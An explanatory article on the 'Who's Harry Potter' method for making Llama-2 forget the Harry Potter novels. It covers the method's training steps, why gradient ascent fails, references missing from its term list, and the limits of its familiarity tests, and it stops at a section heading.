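# Unlearning by Replacing Names: The "Who's Harry Potter" Method and the References No List Contains

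## Removing a subject from a language model, and the many ways to refer to it

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning whose methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data or known a certain subject. The unlearn target is the text or subject that the model should forget. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the target may be a book, a news archive, a private person or a body of dangerous knowledge. In an early attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?*, two Microsoft researchers, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), tried to remove J.K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B, which Meta had released that year. Their method swaps distinctive names and terms for generic ones and trains the model on its own predictions for the altered text. It therefore depends on a list of words, and people can refer to Harry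 Potter in words that are not on the list.

### How a language model completes a sentence

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "Hermione" into "Herm" and "ione", and "Ravenclaw" into four tokens. It also splits "Harry" differently depending on whether a space precedes it, so the model can receive the same name as different tokens.

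The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the original Llama-2 chat model gave 22% to "magic", 17% to "at", 9% to "the" and 8% to "Div". "Div" is presumably the start of "Divination", a subject taught at Hogwarts, the school of magic in the novels. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

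Behind each probability stands a raw score, the logit. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter. The lead of "magic" over "at" in the example comes to a difference of about 0.3. The probabilities also have to add up to one, so lowering the score of one token makes all the others likelier.

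The logits depend on the model's parameters, which in Llama-2-7B are about seven billion numbers. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in a text, then adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely in that context. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure briefly on a small, chosen set of examples. Most parameters affect how the model handles many words, so adjusting them for one prompt can change the response to others, sometimes in unintended ways.

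### Why developers want to remove material

Copyright motivated the Harry Potter work. In the blog post *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich cite reports that Llama-2's training data included Books3, which contains the Potter books and novels by one of the two researchers. The generic prompt "When Harry went back to school that fall" was enough to start the original model on a detailed story set in Rowling's world. Some later models have memorised far more of the actual wording. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports extracting large portions of popular books still in copyright, including Rowling's. On some books, Llama 3 and its successors had memorised ten times as much as that paper's researchers had estimated in the worst case.

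Whether the law requires removal remains open. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and as of early November 2026 a judge had not yet decided whether training on the newspaper's articles counts as fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In November 2025, a Munich court held that memorised song lyrics inside a model are themselves copies, and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing nine songs both in the model and in its outputs (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). Filtering the outputs alone would not satisfy that order. The judgment came from a court of first instance and was not yet final when Meese wrote. In a related case before the EU's Court of Justice, the court's adviser, Szpunar (2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*), considered the questions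 about training hypothetical. He still took the view that training involves acts of reproduction, but reserved the right to refine his opinion on such points.

Privacy law is the other reason to remove a subject from a model. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities (EDPB), counts this among the rights that people exercise most often. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), from France's data protection authority (CNIL), accepts that the right can apply to the model itself as well as the training files, if the model contains personal data. It also accepts that a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be removed from a large language model,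 because retraining is so expensive. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends filtering the output, preferably with general rules against producing personal data rather than a blacklist of people who have complained.

Some legal scholars do not accept the argument from cost. They hold that a person can demand full retraining, since no other method has been theoretically proven to work. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compares their position with the CNIL's.

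### Retraining as the standard of comparison

Retraining means discarding the model and training a new one on the same data without the unlearn target. The removed text cannot have shaped the new model's parameters, so researchers define unlearning by comparison with the retrained model, even when they don't intend to train one.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give the definition in its formal version. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part that the model should forget, and *R* what remains of *D* without *F*. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the texts, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the models that it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on *R*. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below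 a chosen tolerance:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the retrained one, and 𝓛 is the distribution of each. The distance may be between the models' parameters or only between their behaviour.

Exact unlearning is possible without full retraining if the developer prepares for it. One technique, which *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) places among the early work in the field, divides the training data into shards, so that a deletion requires retraining only the part of the system that used the affected shard. This technique can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. Meta spent more than 184,000 GPU-hours training Llama-2-7B (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), while Eldan and Russinovich needed about one for their fine-tuning. They also didn't have Meta's training data,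 so they could not have retrained the model even with enough computing power.

Their title uses "approximate unlearning" in a looser sense than the formula's. They aimed to mimic a model retrained without the books, and they judged success by the answers to test prompts. They did not measure the distance to a retrained Llama-2 or prove a bound on it. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues class the method as knowledge editing rather than unlearning, because it overwrites a model's responses without removing the influence of the data. They are right that the method offers no guarantee, but only experiments can show how thoroughly the overwriting works.

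The retraining standard is harder to apply when the target is a subject rather than a set of files. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Spider-Man. A developer can delete every copyrighted picture of him found in the training data, but photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes may remain, and a model retrained on the rest may still draw something very like him. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove much that nobody wanted to lose.

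The same holds for Harry Potter. Without the seven novels, the training data would still contain reviews, encyclopaedia articles, film listings and fan discussions, and a model retrained on that data could very likely still identify him. Removing the effect of training on the books is therefore different from removing everything a model has learned about him. Eldan and Russinovich targeted the books, but warned that their technique might also remove what the model had learned from the Wikipedia article.

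### The kinds of reference

A person who wants to bring up Harry Potter in a conversation with a model has several means of doing so.

| Kind of reference | Example | How it leads to Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical name | "Harry Potter" | It is his standard name, and the name of the series |
| Shortened name | "Harry" | The surrounding words have to settle which Harry |
| Epithet | "The Boy Who Lived" | It is a fixed phrase that the novels attach to him |
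| Term from the same world | "muggle" | It names a kind of person in the novels, not him |
| Description | "the orphan who slept in a cupboard under the stairs" | It gives facts about him in ordinary words |
| Pronoun | "he" | Everything depends on the context |

Shortened names and epithets are aliases, or other fixed names for the same person. A description instead identifies someone by what is true of him, and anyone who knows the story can make up a new one from ordinary words. One of Eldan and Russinovich's test prompts uses a description and no name from the books. The prompt is for a story about a boy who lives in a cupboard under the stairs, is mistreated by his relatives and later discovers that he has magical abilities.

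Pronouns can help identify a character by linking descriptive details to a person. One of the researchers' examples is the prompt "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was", which the model has to complete. "He" and "scar" together point to one character, though neither word would be useful on a list of distinctive terms.

"Muggle" is the odd one out in the table because in the novels it means a person without magic, and Harry Potter is a wizard. But the word appears so often in writing about the books that a model is likely to continue it with text about wands and wizards. Making a model forget a fictional world therefore requires listing much more than the names of its hero. The list that Eldan and Russinovich used includes "Quidditch" (a sport), "Slytherin" (a school house) and the whole sentence "I solemnly swear that I am up to no good".

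A real person has no such vocabulary. Text about a living author mentions towns, publishers, prizes and dates that also appear in text about thousands of other people. The boundaries of the subject are also less clear. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to forget Stephen King might concern his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of their film versions. A list for one person will therefore tend to be short and consist mainly of names. A list for a fictional world can run to many hundreds of entries, and good results with it do not show that the shorter list would work as well.

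An unlisted reference is any alias or description of the target that is missing from the list. Whether a list could ever include every reference is a separate problem that has to wait until after the tests.

### Three outcomes that tests can confuse

If a tester describes the boy in the cupboard to an unlearned model and asks who he is, the answer may contain the words "Harry Potter". That would show that the model still links the description to the name, but not that it can retell the plot. The model could give the name and then invent a different life for him.

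The answer may also state a true fact without the name, for instance that the boy goes to a school for wizards and makes friends with Ron and Hermione. A test that searches the output for "Harry Potter" would count this as successful forgetting. Correct answers can also be worded in several ways, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used another language model to recognise correct answers because simple word matching misjudges paraphrases.

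The model may also hold the fact internally without ever stating it. Gekhman and colleagues looked for such hidden knowledge in three models of seven to nine billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions such as who wrote a book or who married whom. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, paired every correct answer with every wrong one, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. They compared scores from the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. The probe did better in all three models, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once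 in 1,000 attempts.

Those models had not been trained to forget anything. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) applies a similar idea to unlearned models. The researchers trained a small decoder for each layer of a model to turn the hidden states back into text, then tested it on examples it had not been trained on. Across three widely used test sets, they found that current unlearning methods mostly keep the content out of the output but leave it in the hidden states. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) observes that those test sets normally score only a model's output, so a model can do well on them while still containing much of the target content.

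Content that only a decoder can recover may never reach a chatbot's user, because a decoder needs access to the model's inner workings, which the user does not have. Such content would matter more to a court that asks whether a work is still in the model, as the one in Munich did.

Eldan and Russinovich described their goal as forgetting the link between the entity "Harry Potter" and the entity "magic". If fine-tuning breaks that link, the name, the epithet, the cupboard and the scar should all stop leading the model to the books. If it only changes what the model produces after the listed terms, unlisted references should still lead to the old knowledge. It could also block some unlisted references but not others. Every experiment on the method therefore needs to test how training on the listed terms changes the model's response to the unlisted ones.

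## How the "Who's Harry Potter" method works

Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2 on the Harry Potter books, the same text they wanted it to forget. They left the passages as Rowling wrote them, but at many positions they trained the model to predict a more generic word instead of hers. Most of the method consists of choosing those generic words, and the list of names is used in that step.

### Why penalising correct predictions fails

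A simpler idea is to run the training backwards. Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true next token a low probability. If a developer reverses the sign of the loss, the same procedure makes the true next token less likely. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed using this method, called gradient ascent, against privacy leaks. Results have been mixed. In *MUSE*, a set of tests for unlearning methods, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite one team that removed examples from the Enron email archive with little damage to the model, and another that did serious damage when it tried to remove toxic comments. Eldan and Russinovich got no promising results when they tried gradient ascent on the Potter books.

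They give two examples to explain why. In one, Harry Potter goes up to someone and says "Hello. My name is", and the next word is "Harry". Penalizing "Harry" teaches the model very little about the novels and mostly damages its grasp of the phrase "my name is", which the speaker's name should follow. Someone who had never heard of Hogwarts could predict most words in a novel from a knowledge of English, so penalizing every correct prediction mostly damages the model's English.

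*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) later made a similar point, showing that gradient ascent often fails because the data to forget and the data to keep are statistically dependent, so a developer can't lower performance on one while holding it steady on the other. When the data to forget is a random sample, making the model worse on it inevitably makes the model worse in general. The Potter books are not a random sample, but they share their grammar and most of their vocabulary with the rest of the training data.

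The other example is the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The original model gives "Ron" and "Hermione" almost 100% between them. Suppose the text continues with "Ron", and gradient ascent penalises that token. Let *t* be the penalised token, *p*ₜ its probability and η the size of a training step. If the logits could move independently of one another, one step would change them by

$$\Delta z_t = -\eta\,(1-p_t), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

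As a made-up example, if "Ron" has a probability of 60%, "Hermione" 39% and all other tokens 1% together, the penalty lowers the logit of "Ron" by 0.40η and raises that of "Hermione" by 0.39η. Only 0.01η is left for the rest of the vocabulary, so the main effect is to make Harry's other friend more likely. If "Ron" starts at 99%, its logit falls by only 0.01η per step, so Eldan and Russinovich expected it to take a very large number of steps to dislodge "Ron".

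Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this shift of probability to related answers the squeezing effect. They observed it in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, which they had trained to forget facts about fictional authors. After training the model with a gentler relative of gradient ascent, they asked it which language one of these authors wrote in. It no longer gave its original sentence, but it still answered that she mainly wrote in English, the fact it should have forgotten. When they used plain gradient ascent instead and asked about the professions of another author's parents, the model repeated the word "always" over and over. The formula shows how training can go that far, since the downward push on the token approaches its maximum as *p*ₜ approaches zero.

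*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) observes that methods in this family are still the dominant practical approach, usually with an extra term that rewards the model for keeping its performance on other data. In the paper's experiments with a small image classifier, versions with the same loss on the forgotten data could still behave very differently from each other and from a retrained model.

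### Finding a plausible alternative

Eldan and Russinovich decided that the model needs something to predict in place of "Ron". For every token in the books, they use a generic prediction, which is what a model never trained on the books would predict next. Such a model might continue "Harry Potter studies" with "art", "the sciences" or "at the local elementary school". They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions from Llama-2 itself.

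"Who's Harry Potter?" considers and rejects a shortcut. For each token, a language model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up whenever the token appears in the input. A developer could give "Harry" the embedding of a generic name such as "Jon". But the model would keep what it had learned about Harry, and a user could recover it by switching the same tokens in the prompt and translating the answer back.

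Training examples can weaken the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" if they keep "Harry" in the passage and give a generic word as the answer. An example that also replaced "Harry" with "Jon" in the passage would teach the model nothing new about Harry. The two researchers obtained the generic answers in two ways and then combined them.

### The reinforced model

It isn't clear how to un-train a model on a text, but it is easy to train it further on that text. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2 for three passes over the unlearn target to get what they call the reinforced model. This model contains more knowledge of the books than the baseline model does, and its completions tend to refer to them with very little prompting. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, and "The scar on his" with "forehead", although neither prompt mentions the books.

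This makes it useful as a detector. Both models may put "Ron" and "Hermione" at the top after a sentence in which Harry goes back to class, but the reinforced model gives the two names even higher logits than the baseline model does. A token whose logit rises with extra training on the books is probably tied to them. A token whose logit does not rise is a candidate for the generic prediction. If *v* stands for the whole list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, the comparison gives

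$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

where α is a positive number that sets how heavily a rise counts against a token. In practice a modified version worked better:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With it, a token's score drops if its logit rose but stays the same if its logit fell. That makes sense, because a fall may only mean that names from the books have displaced the token, which is no evidence that the token would make a good replacement.

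Fine-tuning on labels from this formula made "Harry Potter" a much less likely answer to the prompt about the scar. A list of names would not have helped with that prompt.

The reinforced model often fails to supply a generic prediction, though, and Eldan and Russinovich give two likely reasons. First, the two models may rank names from the books differently. When Harry leaves the headmaster's office to find a friend, for example, the baseline model may rank "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, while the reinforced model, which has learned the plot in more detail, reverses them. The formula then lowers the score for "Hermione" and makes "Ron" more likely than before. Second, the probabilities can be saturated. Once a passage has mentioned a main character, completions from the books are already so probable that more training hardly changes them, and the formula depends on those changes.

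### The dictionary of anchor terms

The other source of generic predictions is a rewritten version of the books. Eldan and Russinovich gave random passages to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and told it to extract the names, expressions and entities specific to the text and to suggest a substitute for each that would fit the sentence but was not unique to the books. Each call produced a small dictionary, and the combined dictionary had about 1,500 entries. The researchers call the original expressions anchor terms and the substitutes generic translations.

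| Anchor term | Generic translation |
|---|---|
| Harry | Jon |
| Ron | Tom |
| Hogwarts | Mystic Academy |
| Slytherin | Serpent House |
| Quidditch | Skyball |
| Apparition | Teleportation |
| house-elves | magic servants |
| Felix Felicis | Fortune Elixir |
| Marauder's Map | Explorer's Chart |

Many of the dictionary's translations replace terms specific to Rowling's world with generic fantasy terms. A story about Jon at Mystic Academy, with its magic servants and its Fortune Elixir, is still about magic, so a model given this text will go on predicting spells and potions.

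GPT-4 had learned about Harry Potter, and the researchers concede that this may have helped it recognise what was peculiar to the books. In preliminary experiments, extraction could still work without such knowledge. They also suggest, without having tested it thoroughly, that a developer could find distinctive phrases by counting how often short sequences of words occur. Both methods search a text for distinctive wording, so they will tend to find names and invented words. They are much less likely to pick out "the boy with the scar", because every word in it is ordinary, and they can't extract a description that someone makes up later.

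### Combining the two

The unlearn target is cut up into blocks of 512 tokens, and the same steps apply to each block.

1. Replace every anchor term in the block with its generic translation.
2. Run the baseline model on the translated block and record its logits at every position.
3. Run the reinforced model on the original block and record its logits too.
4. Combine the two sets of logits with the ReLU formula, using α = 5.
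5. At each position, take the token with the highest resulting score as the label.
6. Store the original block together with these labels as a training example.

The published algorithm uses the same formula as before, but with different inputs. The values for *v*_baseline come from the translated text and the reinforced values come from the original, so the difference between them includes the effect of the names as well as the extra training. This largely solves the saturation problem. If "Harry" has already made "Ron" nearly certain, further training can't raise its probability much, but "Ron" is far less likely after "Jon", and the formula includes that difference.

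The example below shows the arithmetic with invented logits and a vocabulary of only three tokens. The original text is "Harry went back to class, where he saw", and the translated text begins with "Jon" instead of "Harry".

| Next token | Baseline model, translated text | Reinforced model, original text | Rise | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 4.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 − 5 × 5.0 = −21.0 |
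| his | 5.0 | 4.5 | none | 5.0 |
| the | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 4.6 − 5 × 0.1 = 4.1 |

"His" has the highest score and becomes the label. It already had the highest baseline logit on the translated text, so the dictionary alone would have produced the same label, and the reinforced model only made the result safer. If the baseline logit for "Ron" had been 5.5, perhaps because the rest of the passage still resembled the books, the dictionary alone would have produced the label "Ron". The combined formula would have given "Ron" a score of 5.5 − 5 × 3.5 = −12.0, and the label would still have been "his".

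Because of ReLU, the fall in the logit of "his" has no effect on its score. Without ReLU, "his" would have gained 2.5 points for falling by 0.5. A small drawback of ReLU is that the formula would treat adding the same amount to every logit as a rise in every token, even though this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The 0.1 rise that lowers the score of "the" by half a point might come from such a shift. The gap for "Ron" is so large that the shift would make no difference.

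The training example from step 5 records only the most likely token, not that "the" came a close second or that "his" was far from certain. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a teacher and a student. The original model reads the text with changed names and supplies a probability for every possible next token, called the teacher distribution, which the new model learns to imitate. The 2023 method corrects this distribution using the reinforced model, then keeps only the most likely token.

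### Names that change in the middle of a passage

Translating names can make a training example contradict itself. Take the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'." In the translated version, Jon goes up to him, so the baseline model predicts "Jon" after "my name is". The training example pairs that prediction with the original text as input, so the model would learn that someone called Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that training on such examples made the model's completions inconsistent.

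The method makes two corrections. When an anchor term recurs within a block, its second and later appearances are excluded from the loss, so the model learns nothing from positions where the text repeats "Harry". The method also lowers the logits of the generic translations of any terms that have already appeared. This handles positions where the book continues with some other word but the baseline model, having already processed text about Jon, tends to predict his name again.

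Tokenization also causes difficulties. Llama-2 tokenizes "Harry" differently after a space, so a program that looks for only one form will miss the other. An anchor term and its translation, such as "Hogwarts" and "Mystic Academy", may also have different numbers of tokens, so positions in the two versions of a block may no longer match after the first replacement. The algorithm therefore records which position in the translated text corresponds to each position in the original. Without this record, the prediction for one word would become the label for another.

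### Fine-tuning on the original text

The last stage fine-tunes the baseline model on the finished examples. Eldan and Russinovich print part of one, from a scene in which Harry, Ron and Hermione search for a small gold cup. The labels replace "Harry" with "Jack" and the first token of "Ravenclaw" with "the". Where Hermione clutches at Ron, the label for "Ron" is "her", and where the characters direct their wands into every nook, the label for "wands" is "gaze".

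The dictionary entry quoted above would have replaced Harry with Jon, not Jack. The labels are the model's own predictions, and the dictionary only changes the text the model predicts from. A label can therefore differ from the book even at a word that no one would put on a list, and "her" is an ordinary way to continue.

At each position, the model receives all the original text before that position in the block. When it learns to predict "Jack", it has just processed "Hermione" and "Ron", so the training pushes it away from Potter-related words in the contexts where it used to predict them. At the many positions where predicting the next word requires only a knowledge of English, the label is usually a word that was already likely under Llama-2. Training on it changes little, so the method avoids most of the damage in the "my name is" example.

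The unlearn target contained 2.1 million tokens from the novels and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about them. The researchers trained the reinforced model with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 3 × 10⁻⁶. For the final fine-tuning, they made two passes at a third of that rate and found that about 150 steps were enough.

Microsoft gives slightly different figures in the model card, the data sheet for the released version (the WHP model): 120 steps, four million tokens and half an hour on four A100 GPUs. Each step covered 128 blocks, or about 65,500 tokens. Two passes over four million tokens would take 122 steps, while two passes over the paper's 3.1 million would take only 95. The released model was therefore probably trained on a somewhat larger dataset than the one the paper describes. Half an hour on four GPUs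 is also two GPU-hours, compared with one in the paper.

A model trained in this way will invent details about Harry Potter rather than respond that the name is unfamiliar. One sample on the model card describes him as a 25-year-old Australian with type 1 diabetes. In their blog post, Eldan and Russinovich attribute such inventions to Llama-2, which tends to make up answers to questions about unfamiliar people. This is correct, but their training labels also build on that habit, because every label is a guess at how the story might continue, and none is an admission of ignorance unless the baseline model would have produced one.

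The researchers regard any loss of general knowledge about the series as an unwanted side effect, and assume that a developer could easily repair it by fine-tuning the model again on the material it should keep. In the model card, however, Microsoft presents the removal of almost all knowledge of the series, including what came from Wikipedia, as part of the model's purpose. A model that can still identify Harry Potter from an encyclopaedia article therefore fails by the model card's standard, but it may have done what the researchers wanted.

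### Partial versions under the same name

Later researchers have often tested something simpler and called it "Who's Harry Potter" or WHP. Liu and colleagues implemented the change of names without the reinforced model, partly to keep the comparison with their own method consistent, and partly because the original experiments had shown that the names did most of the work. Lee and colleagues did the reverse. Their version has no dictionary and no final fine-tuning. Each time the model generates a token, it subtracts a multiple of the difference between the reinforced model's probabilities and the original model's:

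$$p_{\text{unlearned}} = p_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(p_{\text{reinforced}} - p_{\text{original}})$$

This resembles the first formula for the reinforced model but uses probabilities instead of logits. Li and colleagues cite Eldan and Russinovich's work as an example of gradient ascent, but the two had tried that approach and dropped it.

These differences affect what we can conclude from a test result. The version Lee and colleagues used has no list of terms, so we can't use its scores to judge whether a list was long enough. The version Liu and colleagues used depends entirely on the list and lacks the one component that can detect a link to the books when no listed name is present.

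### What training does to an unlisted reference

Suppose that "The Boy Who Lived" were missing from the dictionary, and that a block began with "The Boy Who Lived went back to class, where he saw". It contains nothing to translate, so the baseline and reinforced models receive the same words, and the epithet alone is enough to make "Ron" likely. For illustration, let the baseline logit for "Ron" be 8.0 and the reinforced one 8.2, with "his" at 5.0 and "the" at 4.6. The score for "Ron" is 8.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 7.0, which is still the highest, so the label is "Ron". Fine-tuning then teaches the model to predict "Ron" after the epithet, which preserves the link that the researchers wanted to break. It may even strengthen the link, because training on a label pushes the probability of that token towards 100%.

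The result depends on how much the extra training raises the score for "Ron". "Ron" leads "his" by 3.0 points, so with α = 5, a rise of more than 0.6 would remove it from the top. The reinforced model can therefore handle some unlisted references on its own, especially those whose link to the books was weak before the extra training and strong after it. The prompt about the scar seems to have been one of these. A famous epithet is harder, because the baseline model already predicts the answer strongly and extra training can add little. On this reasoning, leaving a reference off the list does the most harm when the baseline model already links it strongly to the books.

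The opposite can happen when the same epithet appears close to listed terms. Suppose the block mentions Harry and Hogwarts before continuing with "The Boy Who Lived went back to class, where he saw". The translated version replaces the names with Jon and Mystic Academy but keeps the epithet. If the new names influence the baseline model's prediction more than the epithet does, the prediction is generic, the numbers look like those in the first example, and the label is "his". But the training example uses the original text, in which the epithet comes immediately before the sentence's generic ending. Fine-tuning lowers the probability of "Ron" after the whole passage, and the procedure doesn't limit this change to the listed terms. The forgetting may therefore spread to the epithet, even when it later appears on its own.

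The effect may also fail to spread. The model could learn to give generic answers only when "Harry" or "Hogwarts" is present, and respond to the epithet by itself as before. Or the epithet could outweigh the new names in the translated text, and the label would still be "Ron". Liu and colleagues describe a related problem in which facts in a passage conflict with the new name. They address it by explicitly telling the model to use what it knows about the replacement person. Eldan and Russinovich gave no such instruction.

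Both effects follow from the algorithm, but Eldan and Russinovich did not measure how often either occurs. A block of 512 tokens is roughly a page of a novel, and few pages of these novels can lack a listed name, so most unlisted references in the training text probably have one nearby. However, the model uses only what comes earlier in the block, so an epithet at the start of a block has no listed name to influence its prediction, even if many come later.

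To test whether an epithet still leads to Harry, a tester will usually ask for his name. Training can directly discourage that answer only where "Harry" is the next word in the text, and the correction for inconsistent names excludes every such position after the first in each block. If his name appears in a block before the epithet does, the model gets no direct training against answering "Harry" after the epithet. It may learn to stop following "The Boy Who Lived" with Ron, Hermione and Hogwarts and still be able to say who he is.

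## What the authors measured, and the leaks they reported

Eldan and Russinovich graded the fine-tuned model's completions of 300 prompts about the world of the novels. For 30 prompts, they also added up the probability the model gave to words that only someone who knew the books would expect. They call both results Familiarity scores, and a low score means the model's output reveals little knowledge of the books.

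### The completion test

The researchers based each of the 300 prompts on a passage of about 300 words, picked at random from the novels. They gave the passage to GPT-4, which wrote an unfinished sentence that a reader of the series would know how to complete. GPT-4 also listed the references in the sentence and rated how obvious they were, from 1 (a hint only a devoted fan would catch) to 10 (the name of a main character). The researchers asked for a mix of subtle and obvious references, and gave a three-headed dog and a forehead scar as examples of subtle ones.

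The test also included prompts that relied on descriptions rather than names. One was about the boy in the cupboard under the stairs. Another, which named nobody, described someone stranded in London who raises his wand to call a special form of transport for wizards. The original Llama-2 gave the correct answer, "Knight Bus", while the fine-tuned model wrote "Magic Express".

GPT-4 also graded the completions. It had to look for references that were not already in the prompt, so repeating "Hermione" from the prompt did not count. Only two of the four grades counted towards the score.

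| What the completion reveals | Grade | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A name or detail unique to the books | 3 | 5 |
| Something typical of the books, such as wizards, with no hint of it in the prompt | 2 | 1 |
| Something that could be a lucky guess | 1 | 0 |
| No familiarity | 0 | 0 |

The researchers give these weights in an appendix, but they don't say what they divided the total by, and outside teams have interpreted the scale differently. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) thank Eldan for supplying evaluation prompts. They counted 1 for an explicit detail and 0.2 for a thematic one, then divided by the number of completions, so the highest possible score is 1. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) reused the 300 prompts and described a scale from 0 to 5.

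The published scores don't establish whether the scale runs from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 1. To three decimals, all of them are whole numbers divided by 300. The original model's 0.290 is 87/300, and the final 0.007 is 2/300. Weights of 5 for an explicit detail and 1 for a thematic completion would always give whole-number totals, while weights of 1 and 0.2 usually would not, which is evidence for the scale from 0 to 5. But on that scale the original model could have revealed an explicit detail in at most 17 of its 300 completions, which seems very few for a model with so much knowledge of the books. The percentage fall is the same on either scale, but the final score would represent two thematic completions on the scale from 0 to 5, and either two explicit details or ten thematic completions on the scale from 0 to 1.

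GPT-4 was an inaccurate grader. The researchers used its grades while searching for good training settings, then inspected the final model's completions by hand. They don't report how many grades they changed.

A model scores points only by writing text reminiscent of Harry Potter. The fine-tuning discourages such text, so Lynch and colleagues suspect that the score favours the method. A model can also score low without forgetting anything. Thaker and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and began each prompt with an instruction to answer as if the model had never known the series. This cut Llama-2-7B's score by about half, though 20 steps of fine-tuning cut it further. GPT-4, given the same instruction, scored lower than any of the fine-tuned models by refusing to answer.

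### The probability test

For the other test, the researchers chose 30 prompts that they could adapt so that the very next token would show whether the model knew the books. They took the tokens with a noticeable probability and sorted them by hand into idiosyncratic ones, which point to the novels, and generic ones. If *S*ₖ is the set of idiosyncratic tokens for prompt *k*, the score is their total probability, averaged over the prompts:

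$$F_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{k=1}^{30}\ \sum_{i \in S_k} p_i^{(k)}$$

This score ranges from 0 to 1. For one of the prompts, "Harry Potter studies", the probabilities changed as follows during fine-tuning.

| Next token | Original model | 20 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.2241 | 0.2189 | 0.1777 | 0.0764 | 0.0000 |
| Div | 0.0800 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
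| at | 0.1668 | 0.1585 | 0.1578 | 0.2105 | 0.0938 |
| the | 0.0859 | 0.1655 | 0.2027 | 0.2753 | 0.5735 |
| law | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0170 | 0.0344 | 0.0274 |

"Div", as in "Divination", disappeared within 20 steps, while "magic" hardly changed. This may be because the dictionary's translations keep the fantasy setting.

The zeros in these tables are approximate, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities never gives zero. The researchers seem to have replaced small values with zero, since no number between zero and 0.007 appears in any of the tables. A token with a probability of 0.5% would then be shown as zero, but it would still appear in about one in 200 completions.

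Another prompt describes Harry Potter going up the headmaster's tower to tell someone something, and stops at the word "Professor". The original model gave 72% to "D" and 28% to "McG", the beginnings of Dumbledore and McGonagall. After 20 steps, "D" had fallen to 13%, but "S" had risen from zero to 25% and "Qu" to 4%. These are presumably Snape and Quirrell, two other teachers at Hogwarts. Some of the probability had moved to related answers, as the researchers had feared it would move from Ron to Hermione under gradient ascent. The shift was brief, with "S" down to 5% after 40 steps and zero after 100.

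The sorting by hand affects what the score can detect. One prompt is set in a Defense against the Dark Arts class and breaks off just before it names the place where a boy feels his scar. The original model predicted "forehead" with certainty. After 120 steps the most likely answer was "hand", at 62%, but "fore", the first token of "forehead", still had 19%. Eldan and Russinovich name both this prompt and "Harry Potter studies" as examples from the 30, but their score can't include both "fore" and "magic", because at 60 steps those two tokens alone would have added 0.018 to the average, and the published score is 0.012. "Magic" is the researchers' own example of a word that the model should avoid, so they probably counted "forehead" as generic. That is defensible, since foreheads are a common place for a scar, but it means the score would miss one of the best-known facts about Harry Potter.

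### The fall in Familiarity and its cost

Both scores fell steeply, and most of the fall came in the first 20 steps.

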